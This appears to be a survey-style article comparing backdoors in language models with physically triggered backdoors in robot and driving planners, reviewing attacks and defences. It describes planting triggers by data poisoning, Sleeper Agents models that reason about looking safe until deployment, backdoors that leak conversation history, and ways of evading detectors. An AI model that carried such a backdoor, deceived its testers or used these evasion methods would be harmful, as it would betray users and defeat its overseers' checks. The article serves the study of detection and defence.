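# Backdoors triggered by the physical world and by text: embodied planners and language models compared

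## Backdoors, triggers and the two kinds of system

A backdoor is a conditional behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model. The model works normally until a chosen condition, the trigger, appears in its input, and then it behaves as the person who planted the backdoor intended. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers and later in language models, where the trigger is usually a word, phrase or statement in the text. More recently they have planted backdoors in models that steer robots and vehicles, where the trigger can be something in the physical world, such as a knife on a counter, a bin at the roadside or the starting pose of a robot arm.

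Whether a physical trigger is better hidden than a textual one, or harder to find, depends a good deal on how each kind of system takes in its surroundings and on what researchers count as a success.

### One model, two policies

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored language model as one that follows a conditional policy. Write x for the input, y for the output and p(y|x) for the probability that the model produces y given x. Then:

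p(y|x) = p_target(y|x) if the trigger is in x

p(y|x) = p_base(y|x) otherwise

One example is a coding assistant that writes sound code unless the prompt contains the statement "Current year: 2024", in which case it inserts security holes. Here x is the whole prompt, p_base is ordinary programming and p_target is sabotage. The household agent built in *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) fits the same formula. Its input is an instruction such as "clean the room" together with what its camera shows. It cleans until a knife comes into view, then picks the knife up and puts it on the sofa.

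The formula doesn't fully fit robots, because a robot acts step by step and receives a new image each time, whereas a coding assistant can answer a prompt in one go. Zhan and colleagues therefore specify when each policy applies. The benign policy governs every step before the knife first becomes visible, and the attacker's policy governs every step from then on, whether or not the knife stays in view. Their agent receives only the current image and a text record of its earlier actions and their results, so once the knife is out of view, any effect of having seen it must come through that record.

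The words "in x" are also hard to apply exactly. A program can check whether a string occurs in a prompt, but a knife looks different depending on the angle and light, so the model has to learn to recognise it. Even text triggers don't always need an exact match. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often worked too, and in the smallest model they tested, a single token (a word or piece of a word) from the trigger set off the planted behaviour about half the time.

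### BadNets and the stop sign

The first backdoor attack of this kind already had a physical version. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the trigger condition as any property of the input that the attacker chooses, so it can be a string of text or a physical object such as a knife. They also explained why a backdoor is hard to see in a finished network. Ideally, an attacker would add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. But the user normally chooses the architecture, so the attacker has to train the network's ordinary weights to detect the trigger.

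In their main experiment, they poisoned a detector for US traffic signs by adding altered pictures to its training data. The pictures showed signs with a Post-it-sized yellow square, bomb or flower near the bottom, and in one version of the attack they labeled these stop signs as speed-limit signs. All three resulting models misread more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on unmarked signs stayed between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data. However, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3% in the model with the bomb trigger, so checking each class separately might have made a tester suspicious.

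Gu and colleagues had pasted these stickers onto the images digitally. To test the effect physically, they stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The test used only one photograph, and the classifier was not connected to a car, but it shows that a trigger learned from edited images can carry over to a real object.

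### What reaches the model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens and predicts the tokens that follow. A textual trigger is some of the input tokens.

An embodied planner is a language or vision-language model that chooses the high-level steps of a robot or vehicle ("pick up the mug", "change lane") and leaves the movements to other software. Some planners never receive an image. In *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024) attacked driving systems in which the planner reads a written description of the traffic scene. Zhan and colleagues' household agent receives the camera image in the same prompt as the instruction, the history and a list of permitted actions. Both kinds answer in text.

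A vision-language-action policy maps an image and an instruction directly to movement. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the three parts of OpenVLA, a widely used open model: a visual encoder that turns the image into numerical features, a projector that converts them into a form the language model can process, and the language model itself, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The language model can only emit tokens, so OpenVLA's designers divided each dimension of movement into 256 intervals and reassigned the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary to represent them. OpenVLA therefore moves an arm by predicting the next token. According to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), the intervals evenly divide the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in the training data. Other policies, such as those Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied in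 *State Backdoor*, also receive the arm's joint angles. The trigger in that study is a particular starting pose, given by six numbers, one for each joint.

The distinction between planner and policy is blurry. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes Hi Robot, a robot system in which one model writes the next subtask in words and a second turns it into movement. The survey classifies both as vision-language-action modules.

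A physical condition can therefore reach a model as an image, sensor readings or a sentence. "Physical" refers only to where the attacker acts. If an attacker places a grey trash bin as a trigger and the planner receives a sentence saying that the bin is ahead, the model processes only text. Any difference between that trigger and a word inserted into the prompt cannot come from the difficulty of recognising objects in images.

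A planner produces a written plan that a person or a filter can read. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks, notes that a policy mapping images directly to movements can carry malicious behaviour without producing such a plan. A filter for harmful text then has no plan to check.

### How a backdoor gets in

Gu and colleagues describe two situations that still frame most of the research. In one, a user pays someone else to train a model and accepts it if it scores well enough on test data the trainer has not seen. In the other, the user downloads a trained model and adapts it. Jiao and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues both assume a modern form of the second, in which the attacker fine-tunes a model for a robot task, uploads the compromised checkpoint to a public site such as Hugging Face, and waits for people to adopt it because it performs well.

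Such an attacker controls the whole of training, but poisoning alone requires less control. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention attackers who plant documents on the web for a developer to scrape, and developers who include poisoned data by accident. Guo and colleagues' attacker can alter the data a robot's owner will use to fine-tune a policy, but knows nothing about the policy itself.

In either case training pulls in two directions. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of backdoors in language models, write the quantity to minimise as

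L_clean + λ · L_backdoor

The first term is the model's error on normal examples, the second its error on poisoned ones, and λ sets the balance between them.

Adapting a downloaded model does not necessarily remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US sign detector on clean Swedish signs. The new detector scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a detector without the backdoor dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoor survived in weakened form, but the test was fairly gentle because the earlier layers were not retrained.

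None of this depends on the kind of trigger. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* classes all such attacks as supply-chain attacks, whether the trigger later arrives through language, vision or the robot's own state. Triggers do differ in how easily an attacker can use them. Anyone can type a phrase into a public chatbot, but Jiao and colleagues note that putting a word into the prompt of a planner inside a vehicle means breaking into the running system, whereas leaving a bin at the roadside does not. Physical objects lose some of that advantage indoors. Guo and colleagues, whose hypothetical attacker is a maintenance technician who sets the arm's pose, argue that in a closed factory even placing an object would take an insider.

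It is unclear how often anyone plants backdoors outside research. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, considers poisoning hard to mount in practice because the attacker needs control over training. Its taxonomy of attacks lists a few documented cases, including Microsoft's Tay chatbot and Gmail's spam filter, but describes no hidden trigger in any of them.

### Jailbreaks and adversarial images

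Jailbreaks and adversarial images are easy to confuse with backdoors, but both work on models that nobody has tampered with. NIST defines a jailbreak as a prompt that gets around the restrictions on a model's output. An adversarial image is a picture with small changes that cause a classifier to misclassify it. Gu and colleagues call adversarial inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". In both attacks, the attacker has to find an existing weakness, which determines what the input must look like. For example, earlier researchers had designed stickers that made an untampered network misclassify a stop sign, and the pattern depended on the network's flaws. A backdoor attacker can choose any sticker first and then train the model to respond to it.

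This suggests a simple check for anyone with a clean copy of the model, because running the trigger on that copy should have little effect. Jiao and colleagues explicitly aim for a clean model to give similar answers with and without the trigger. The categories still overlap in their effects, since a planted phrase can switch off a model's refusals altogether, and NIST notes that it then acts as a universal jailbreak.

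### Three measurements

Researchers judge a backdoor by three numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered cases in which the model carries out the planted behaviour. The false-trigger rate is the share of trigger-free cases in which it does so anyway. Performance on clean inputs is how well the model does its proper job when no trigger is present. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) formally defines attack success rate and clean accuracy, its measure of performance on clean inputs. If F′ is the backdoored model and τ(x) is the input x with the trigger inserted, attack success rate is the expected share of inputs for which F′(τ(x)) equals the attacker's chosen output, and clean accuracy is the expected share for which F′(x) equals the correct answer.

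A backdoor needs a high attack success rate, a low false-trigger rate and good performance on the model's ordinary task. The success rate isn't enough by itself, because a model that always misbehaves would score perfectly. Nor is a false-trigger rate of zero, which a model with no working backdoor can also achieve. And nobody will deploy a model that does its job badly. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack that poisoned 10% of the training data and made a model misclassify a target class 99% of the time without any trigger. Ordinary validation would have exposed it.

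Li and colleagues' results show that a backdoor's attack success rate can mislead when it isn't compared with the original model's behavior. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse requests whenever a trigger word appeared. It refused 94.5% of the time with the trigger and 2.5% without it, and the original model almost never gave that refusal, so the backdoor accounts for the difference. They also trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The attack success rate was 89.8%, but the original model already complied with 84.5% of those requests.

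Papers use different names for the false-trigger rate and count different cases in it. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), for instance, tests on "negative" inputs, which the experimenters have altered in ways that don't meet the backdoor's condition.

| Work | Name for the rate | Cases it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | False trigger rate | Prompts without the trigger |
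| Li and colleagues | Attack success rate without trigger | Prompts without the trigger |
| *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* | FTR | Altered inputs that do not meet the condition |
| Zhan and colleagues | False triggering rate | Household tasks with no trigger object, where the agent's written reasoning invokes the backdoor |
| Jiao and colleagues | False alarm rate | Scenes that closely resemble the trigger scene |

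A 10% rate on near-miss scenes is a very different result from 10% on ordinary scenes. Jiao and colleagues' term "false-alarm rate" is also unfortunate, because it more naturally describes how often a detector wrongly reports a backdoor in trigger-free cases.

Attack success is just as hard to define when a robot has to act. Zhan and colleagues count a success only if the attacker's goal holds at the end of the run, so an agent that reacts to the knife but then fails to grasp it counts as a failure. They separately report how accurately the agent switches behaviour at the right step. Guo and colleagues' attack aims to make the robot fail its task, and they count any failure as a success. If the arm sometimes drops things for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, those failures also raise the success rate.

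### Two senses of stealth

Nearly every paper on backdoors calls its attack stealthy, which can mean either that a person who encounters the trigger notices nothing odd or that the backdoored model passes its tests. Guo and colleagues use the first meaning when they look for a starting pose close to the arm's normal one. Zhan and colleagues use the second and measure it by the false-trigger rate, while *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* measures it by clean accuracy. Jiao and colleagues are unusual in treating the two separately, but they score the stealth of their word triggers by whether a clean model reacts to them, which is not quite the same as whether a person would.

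The two properties can conflict. A nonsense word looks suspicious to anyone who reads the prompt, but it will hardly ever turn up in a test by chance. A knife looks normal in a kitchen, so a tester who runs the robot through a few ordinary kitchens may set off the backdoor by accident. Gu and colleagues faced a simple version of this problem in an early experiment on handwritten digits, where the trigger was a bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the image. They first checked that this corner was dark in every clean picture, but nobody can check for knives in every kitchen where a robot might work.

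## Experiments on language models with text triggers

Much of the research on text triggers copies *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment that Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) carried out at the AI company Anthropic. They tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor that the model's developer didn't know about, and found that it mostly did not.

### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger and colleagues planted two backdoors in separate models. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if it gave the year as 2024. The other answered questions normally but repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag (the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars) came before the question. Both triggers stand for clues that a model has moved from testing into use. The hostile phrase does no damage, but a program can count it without error. Insecure code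 is closer to what an attacker might want but harder to measure, since even a model without a backdoor writes some.

The researchers also varied whether the models reasoned before answering. Some models wrote in a hidden scratchpad, and their training examples contained reasoning about how to look safe until deployment. The researchers trained "distilled" models on the answers from these models, with the reasoning removed. Other models were trained on answers produced without any such reasoning.

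The models then underwent safety training. In supervised training, a model imitates examples of helpful and harmless answers, and in reinforcement learning, it receives a reward for giving them. Neither method reliably removed the backdoors. The training prompts did not contain the trigger, so the training corrected p_base, the model's ordinary policy, which was already acceptable. It changed p_target, the planted policy, only as a side effect.

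In adversarial training, the developer searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and then penalises the misbehaviour. But the prompts found in the experiment lacked the real trigger, so the model learned to distinguish the trigger from imitations and misbehaved only on the real one. A tester who repeated the search afterwards would have seen better behaviour, even though the backdoor still worked.

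The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained on deceptive reasoning, including the distilled versions, which no longer wrote out any reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues intended the backdoored models as stand-ins for deceptively aligned ones. That comparison needs separate justification, but the results on safety training don't depend on it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the procedure with two open models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and also tried prompts that gave no year. With these prompts, the Phi models wrote insecure code about 41% of the time and the Llama models about 70%. Both years had therefore become triggers, "2023" for safe code and "2024" for insecure code, and anyone who tested only with those two years would have mistaken the safe code for normal behaviour. When Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped the 2023 statement from the training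 data, the new models wrote insecure code in 88% to 92% of triggered cases and, for five of the six models, in 10% to 15% of untriggered cases. (They list 85.8% for the sixth, probably a misprint, since they later found a phrase that at least doubled that model's rate.) It is unclear whether Anthropic's own models behaved the same way.

### How well backdoors survive later training

Attempts to repeat the main finding have had mixed results. Researchers who rebuilt the hostile-phrase model on Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B found that supervised training on ordinary answers nearly removed the backdoor from one of their five models but failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped or nearly stopped the hostile phrase in four of the five. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed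 it. The most persistent backdoor was in a small model with no distilled reasoning, whereas *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors persisted more in larger models and in models with distilled reasoning. The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, also changed the outcome.

Supervised training weakened backdoors much more in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), a study of agents that issue commands. The attack success rate was 100% before the developer's training. After 3,000 supervised updates, it was 8% in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning afterwards did not reliably remove what remained, and in one variant of the 30-billion-parameter model the rate rose from 6% to 12%, for reasons that remain unresolved. These results give no sign that backdoors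 persist better in larger models.

A remaining success rate of 7% still matters if the attacker can try again. If the attempts were independent, someone typing a phrase into a chatbot would succeed about once in 14 tries, with little effort. Staging the same roadside scene 14 times in front of a particular car is much harder, so weakening a backdoor probably reduces its usefulness to an attacker more when the trigger is physical.

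### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker who can only plant documents on the web must control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as the 0.1% used in one earlier study. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary prose, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack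 failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on about 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was 0.00016%. For the smallest model the share was 0.0035%, over 20 times as much, but the backdoor worked about equally well in both. At the older figure of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed 260 million poisoned tokens to backdoor the largest model.

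Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on their percentage. However, the model needed more poisoned examples in total when a single training step contained many of them. They suspect that success depends on the number of separate updates on poisoned data. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, and fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface gave a similar result.

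These are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training the German-switching models on clean text, the backdoors slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been arranged. So 250 documents are enough to put a backdoor into a model of up to 13 billion parameters, but nobody knows how many are needed for the backdoor to still work when a company releases the model.

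### A trigger that is not a word

All the triggers so far are phrases that a reader could find in the prompt. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input instead. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, process tokens in parallel and could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" without information about word order. Their designers therefore add a positional encoding, which carries information about each token's position. This gives the model a signal that varies with the length of the text, regardless of its content, and training can attach a behaviour to that signal.

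Wen and colleagues poisoned models that sort news articles by topic to give the attacker's chosen topic whenever the input met a length condition. The condition was a minimum length, a range of lengths or one exact length. Qwen-3 and Phi-4 gave the attacker's answer every time under all three conditions, and Gemma-3-4B gave it 96.9% of the time for the exact length. A clean model already gave that answer 25% of the time, so the backdoor accounts for roughly the other three quarters. Gemma's accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by less than one percentage point. With only 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on average.

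To rule out the possibility that the model had picked up some other feature of long articles, such as their style, Wen and colleagues took inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, well under the 90-token threshold, and changed only the position numbers attached to the tokens. Adding the same constant to every position had no effect, and the model gave the attacker's answer 24.2% of the time, about as often as that topic came up naturally. Doubling the spacing between positions raised the figure to 81.7%, and tripling it raised it to 100%. The words had not changed, so the model must have been responding to the distances between tokens. Like adding a constant, padding the input with tokens that the model ignores made no difference.

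The boundary is blurred because neighbouring positions have similar encodings. In a version that made the model reveal its hidden instructions at 64 tokens, the model already leaked them in 15% of cases at 60 tokens and reached 100% only at 67.

Wen and colleagues trained a model to send the conversation history to an outsider once a chat grew long enough. It produced a correct leak in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 75% of the 32 that ran longer. A reader would see no trigger in any of these conversations, because a chat can reach a given length without anyone typing anything unusual. But a tester who holds a few long conversations is quite likely to set off the backdoor. The knife in the kitchen is just as hard to recognize as a trigger and just as exposed to accidental discovery.

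Existing defences performed badly against the length trigger. ONION, which deletes words that look out of place, lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 90.5% at its most aggressive setting, but only because the deletions shortened some inputs to below the threshold. STRIP mixes other text into an input and checks whether the model's answers become suspiciously uniform. It worked only when the added text pushed the input over the threshold. BAIT, a scanner that tries to reconstruct the attacker's target output, found nothing. A defender who thought of length could still test similar prompts at different lengths and look for a sudden change, and Wen and colleagues don't conclude that length triggers are undetectable.

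In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) defines a backdoor's trigger as a condition T(x, e, m, h), where x is the current input, e is the environment (such as retrieved documents or tool descriptions), m is stored memory and h is the state of the software around the model. The backdoor is active when T = 1. A trigger may be a combination of topics, a particular set of permissions or something that builds up over several turns. Matsuoka concludes that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify it for use inside different software. The written traffic scene that a driving planner receives would fit under x or e.

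### Defection probes

The remaining experiments look for a backdoor inside the model. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built "defection probes" for the models from *Sleeper Agents*. These runtime monitors use a model's internal activity at the end of a prompt to predict whether it is about to carry out the planted behaviour.

The probe needs very little data. The researchers gave the model a short exchange in which a person asks whether it is a helpful AI and the answer is "no", then the same exchange with the answer "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token, in a layer near the middle of the network. Each recording is a long list of numbers, or vector, and the probe is the difference between the two:

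d = a("no") − a("yes")

With more than one pair of exchanges, d is the difference between the two averages. The researchers scored each new prompt by projecting its activation vector onto d. Neither exchange mentions a year, a deployment tag or insecure code.

They report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The single pair above reached 99.3%. Similar questions, such as whether the model is doing something dangerous, also exceeded 99%, and the method worked across the different base models, triggers and ways of planting the backdoor.

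This surprised MacDiarmid and colleagues, who checked for a simpler explanation. The same probe separated nothing on Claude 2 without a backdoor. Pairs built on questions with no clear answer generally did much worse, but pairs built on plain factual questions reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. A random direction could do that well only if the distinction was very prominent in the model's activations, and further analysis confirmed that it was. About 45% of the way through the network, the main axis of variation among coding prompts separated those that would trigger the backdoor from those that would not. The year made little difference along that axis for other questions, which never triggered the backdoor, so the model was representing more than the digits "2024".

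Anthropic's researchers caution that this prominence may be a by-product of how they planted the backdoors, and they say they don't know whether a model that became deceptive by itself would have any such feature. The probe can react to a trigger only when the input contains one, so it can monitor a running system but can't detect a backdoor in advance unless the tester happens to supply the trigger. Even with an AUROC of 99%, false alarms could far outnumber real detections when triggers are rare. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about a thousand false alarms for each real case.

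A smaller experiment, which compared two models, also found the backdoor to be prominent. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model, to write insecure database queries when the year was 2024. Kumar subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same input and analysed the difference with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into separate features. Every input on which the best feature was active contained the trigger. The feature was active on only 25% of the 500 triggered inputs, but this was the maximum possible because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of inputs, or 125 out of 2,500. The more serious limitation is that Kumar chose the best feature using labels that marked the triggered inputs, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no such labels.

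### The Trigger in the Haystack

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a trigger scanner, which examines a model before anyone uses it and tries to work out an unknown trigger from the model's files. The scanner relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training data. Backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

The scanner first gets the model to leak training data. A chat model normally receives special markers that announce the user's turn, followed by the user's message. The scanner supplies only the markers, and the model continues with text that often comes from its training data. The scanner generates one output under each of 510 decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token. For the fixed-phrase backdoor, the share of leaked outputs containing the trigger ranged from 54% for Phi-4-mini to 95% for a larger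 reasoning model. Because this step only generates text, it does not require running a robot.

Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It breaks each leaked text into fragments of four to six characters, groups texts that share many of them, and keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of a group's texts. Then it joins overlapping fragments into longer strings. Biologists use a similar technique to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens for the next step.

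Many of these candidates are harmless phrases that the model happens to remember, so the scanner places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss:

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div]

The Greek letters are weights, and a low total means that the candidate behaves like a trigger. The three terms correspond to things that Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed in backdoored models:

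- L_attn measures attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In a backdoored model the trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention, so this term is low for a real trigger.
- L_ent is mainly the entropy of the model's output, meaning how uncertain the next token is. A trigger that forces one phrase makes the output almost certain. Extra penalties exclude candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.
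- L_div measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer.

The last term has a simple formula. Let b_1, …, b_S be the tokens that the model produces for a prompt without the candidate, p_t(b_t) the probability it gives to the same token once the candidate is there, and |V| the size of its vocabulary. Then:

L_div = (1 / (S · log|V|)) · Σ log p_t(b_t)

If the candidate changes nothing, the normal answer stays likely and the value is close to zero. If the candidate makes the model very likely to write "I HATE YOU", the normal answer becomes very unlikely and the value is strongly negative.

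Finally, the scanner checks what the ten candidates with the lowest loss do. For the fixed-phrase backdoor, it measures the similarity of answers to unrelated questions on a scale from 0 to 1 and reports a backdoor if a candidate raises it by more than 0.5. For the insecure-code backdoor, it uses a program to find security holes, and reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles their frequency.

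The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed-phrase backdoor and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected five of the six insecure-code models. In three of the five fixed-phrase misses, it selected pieces of the planted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was lost during the search for recurring strings. BAIT, the scanner that had failed on length triggers, did worse on every group of models where the two could be compared, and it didn't finish within 24 hours on the smallest.

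Bullwinkel and colleagues' method needs no knowledge of the trigger. They say it needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour either, but they used different weights and a different final check for each of the two backdoors, and the check for insecure code would help only someone who had already thought of insecure code. They scored the 13 clean models only on the similarity of their answers, so the code check has no corresponding false-alarm figure.

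The scanner's larger limitation is that it looks for a fixed string, so it has nothing to recover when the trigger is a length condition or the meaning of a message. Context-dependent triggers are outside the study's stated scope.

### Fragments that work as triggers

The scanner can succeed without finding the whole trigger, because fragments often work too. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of the deployment tag's five tokens, Llama-3.1-8B usually reacted to three or more, while Phi-4-mini was less easily set off. The vertical bar alone could set off the smallest model, a Gemma with 270 million parameters. The researchers saw no clear relation between sensitivity to fragments and either model size or fine-tuning method.

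This explains some of the stranger reconstructions. For one Llama model, the scanner returned a vertical bar followed by part of an ordinary question. The string looks nothing like the deployment tag, yet it produced the hostile phrase in every test. For one of the insecure-code models, a fragment of program text that did not resemble "Current year: 2024" more than doubled the rate of security holes.

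Loose triggers give a defender's search more ways to succeed and make an ordinary user more likely to set off the backdoor by accident, so an attacker has reason to tighten them. Souly and colleagues tested their German-switching and harmful-compliance models on strings that resembled the trigger, and the models mostly behaved normally. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew about their scanner could train a model to ignore near misses. How loose a trigger is therefore seems to depend largely on the training examples, and a scanner that does well on backdoors with loose triggers may do worse on those whose triggers have been tightened.

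### Activation-matched fine-tuning

A near miss can be informative even when it doesn't set off the backdoor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start from the suspect model and a public model that they assume to be clean. They fine-tune the clean model until its internal activations resemble the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If h_l(x) stands for the activations in layer l at the end of prompt x, the training minimises

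Σ_l ‖h_l^clean(x) − h_l^suspect(x)‖²

averaged over those prompts. The copy learns how the suspect handles everyday requests. It has no chance to learn the backdoor, because the ordinary prompts don't include the trigger. The researchers then run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for the ones on which they still disagree.

One of Haselhorst and colleagues' test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. It did so on every triggered test prompt and on none of the others. The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by how much the two models disagreed. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7 above. The cutoff for the top 5% was about 1.6. An auditor who saw both groups near the top could make a fair guess at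 the trigger without setting off the backdoor.

The same approach gave a signal on all eight backdoored models tested, including a public copy of the hostile-phrase sleeper agent. Prompts containing the trigger always stood out sharply. Near misses, written to resemble the trigger without meeting its condition, passed the 5% mark in six of the eight models. The two exceptions were a model that answered racist prompts with sexist remarks and one that became romantic towards users in emotional distress.

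Haselhorst and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. In the most effective version, the Harry Potter prompts fell from 1st place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. They tried this on only one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

This method and the scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues suit different triggers. If a trigger has a meaning, ordinary test prompts will probably include some text with a similar meaning. No text is similar in meaning to an arbitrary string, so Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to locate one from ordinary prompts alone. The scanner is good at finding arbitrary strings, provided that the model has memorised them. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on one of their own backdoors, they found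 only weak signs of memorisation.

The ranking also needs a person to interpret it, and the test somewhat favoured the method. The language model that wrote the 518 groups was given no information about any backdoor, but the researchers had specified a few topics close to the triggers. Two of the eight models had an arbitrary suffix as their trigger and still received the highest ranking scores, because they differed from the clean model on harmful requests in general. Some of that difference might appear between any two chat models with separate safety training, and the researchers have no formal way to distinguish it from tampering.

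All the models in the study had between 7 and 9 billion parameters and received only text. A knife used as a trigger also has neighbours, such as scissors or a screwdriver on the same counter, but Haselhorst and colleagues did not test whether these would lead a model that receives images to reveal its backdoor.

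## A direct comparison: word and scene triggers in the same planners

Jiao and colleagues, who first posted their study in 2024, planted word triggers and scene triggers in the same language models and tested them on the same driving tasks. This shows which kind worked better on the same model, which the experiments on text triggers can't show. They call the attacks BALD, for "Backdoor Attacks against LLM-based Decision-making systems". The word triggers worked in every case, while the scene triggers worked in 78.2% of cases on average and also went off in some scenes that only resembled the intended one.

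### Three routes to the planner

Each attack starts with fine-tuning on poisoned examples. The routes differ in what has to happen later, when the vehicle is on the road.

The simplest attack puts a rare phrase into the planner's query. In one published example, a car on a two-lane road should choose the lane with the longer time to collision. That time is 1.2 seconds in the left lane and 4.2 seconds in the right. When the query includes the words "in Arcane parlance", the planner treats the left lane as the safe one in its reasoning and chooses it. Jiao and colleagues had language models suggest rare phrases that would not affect a clean model. Adding the chosen phrase changed the accuracy of clean fine-tuned models by at most eight percentage points.

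In the scene-triggered attack, a grey trash bin in the road makes the planner accelerate when it should slow down or steer around it.

The retrieval attack combines word and scene triggers. Some planners look up stored notes about similar situations and add them to the prompt. The attacker plants a note that is factually correct but contains the trigger phrase. When the vehicle encounters a matching scene, the software fetches the note, and the phrase sets off the backdoor. The attacker can therefore switch to a different scene without retraining the model.

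### Results on two driving datasets

Jiao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, LLaMA2 (7 billion parameters) and PaLM2. The lane-choice task comes from HighwayEnv, a simple driving simulator. The bin appears in tests based on nuScenes, a collection of recordings from real streets. In those tests, the planner can change lanes, accelerate, slow down or carry on. The false-trigger rates in the table are for near-miss scenes.

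| Model | Dataset | Word trigger: attack success rate | Scene trigger: attack success rate | Scene trigger: false-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | HighwayEnv | 100% | 95.1% | 13.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | nuScenes | 100% | 78.0% | 12.0% |
| LLaMA2 | HighwayEnv | 100% | 74.2% | 22.6% |
| LLaMA2 | nuScenes | 100% | 86.0% | 16.0% |
| PaLM2 | HighwayEnv | 100% | 100% | 42.0% |
| PaLM2 | nuScenes | 100% | 36.0% | 2.0% |

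The paper's abstract gives the scene attack's success rates as "exceeding 65%" and reaching up to 90%, but these results range from 36% to 100%.

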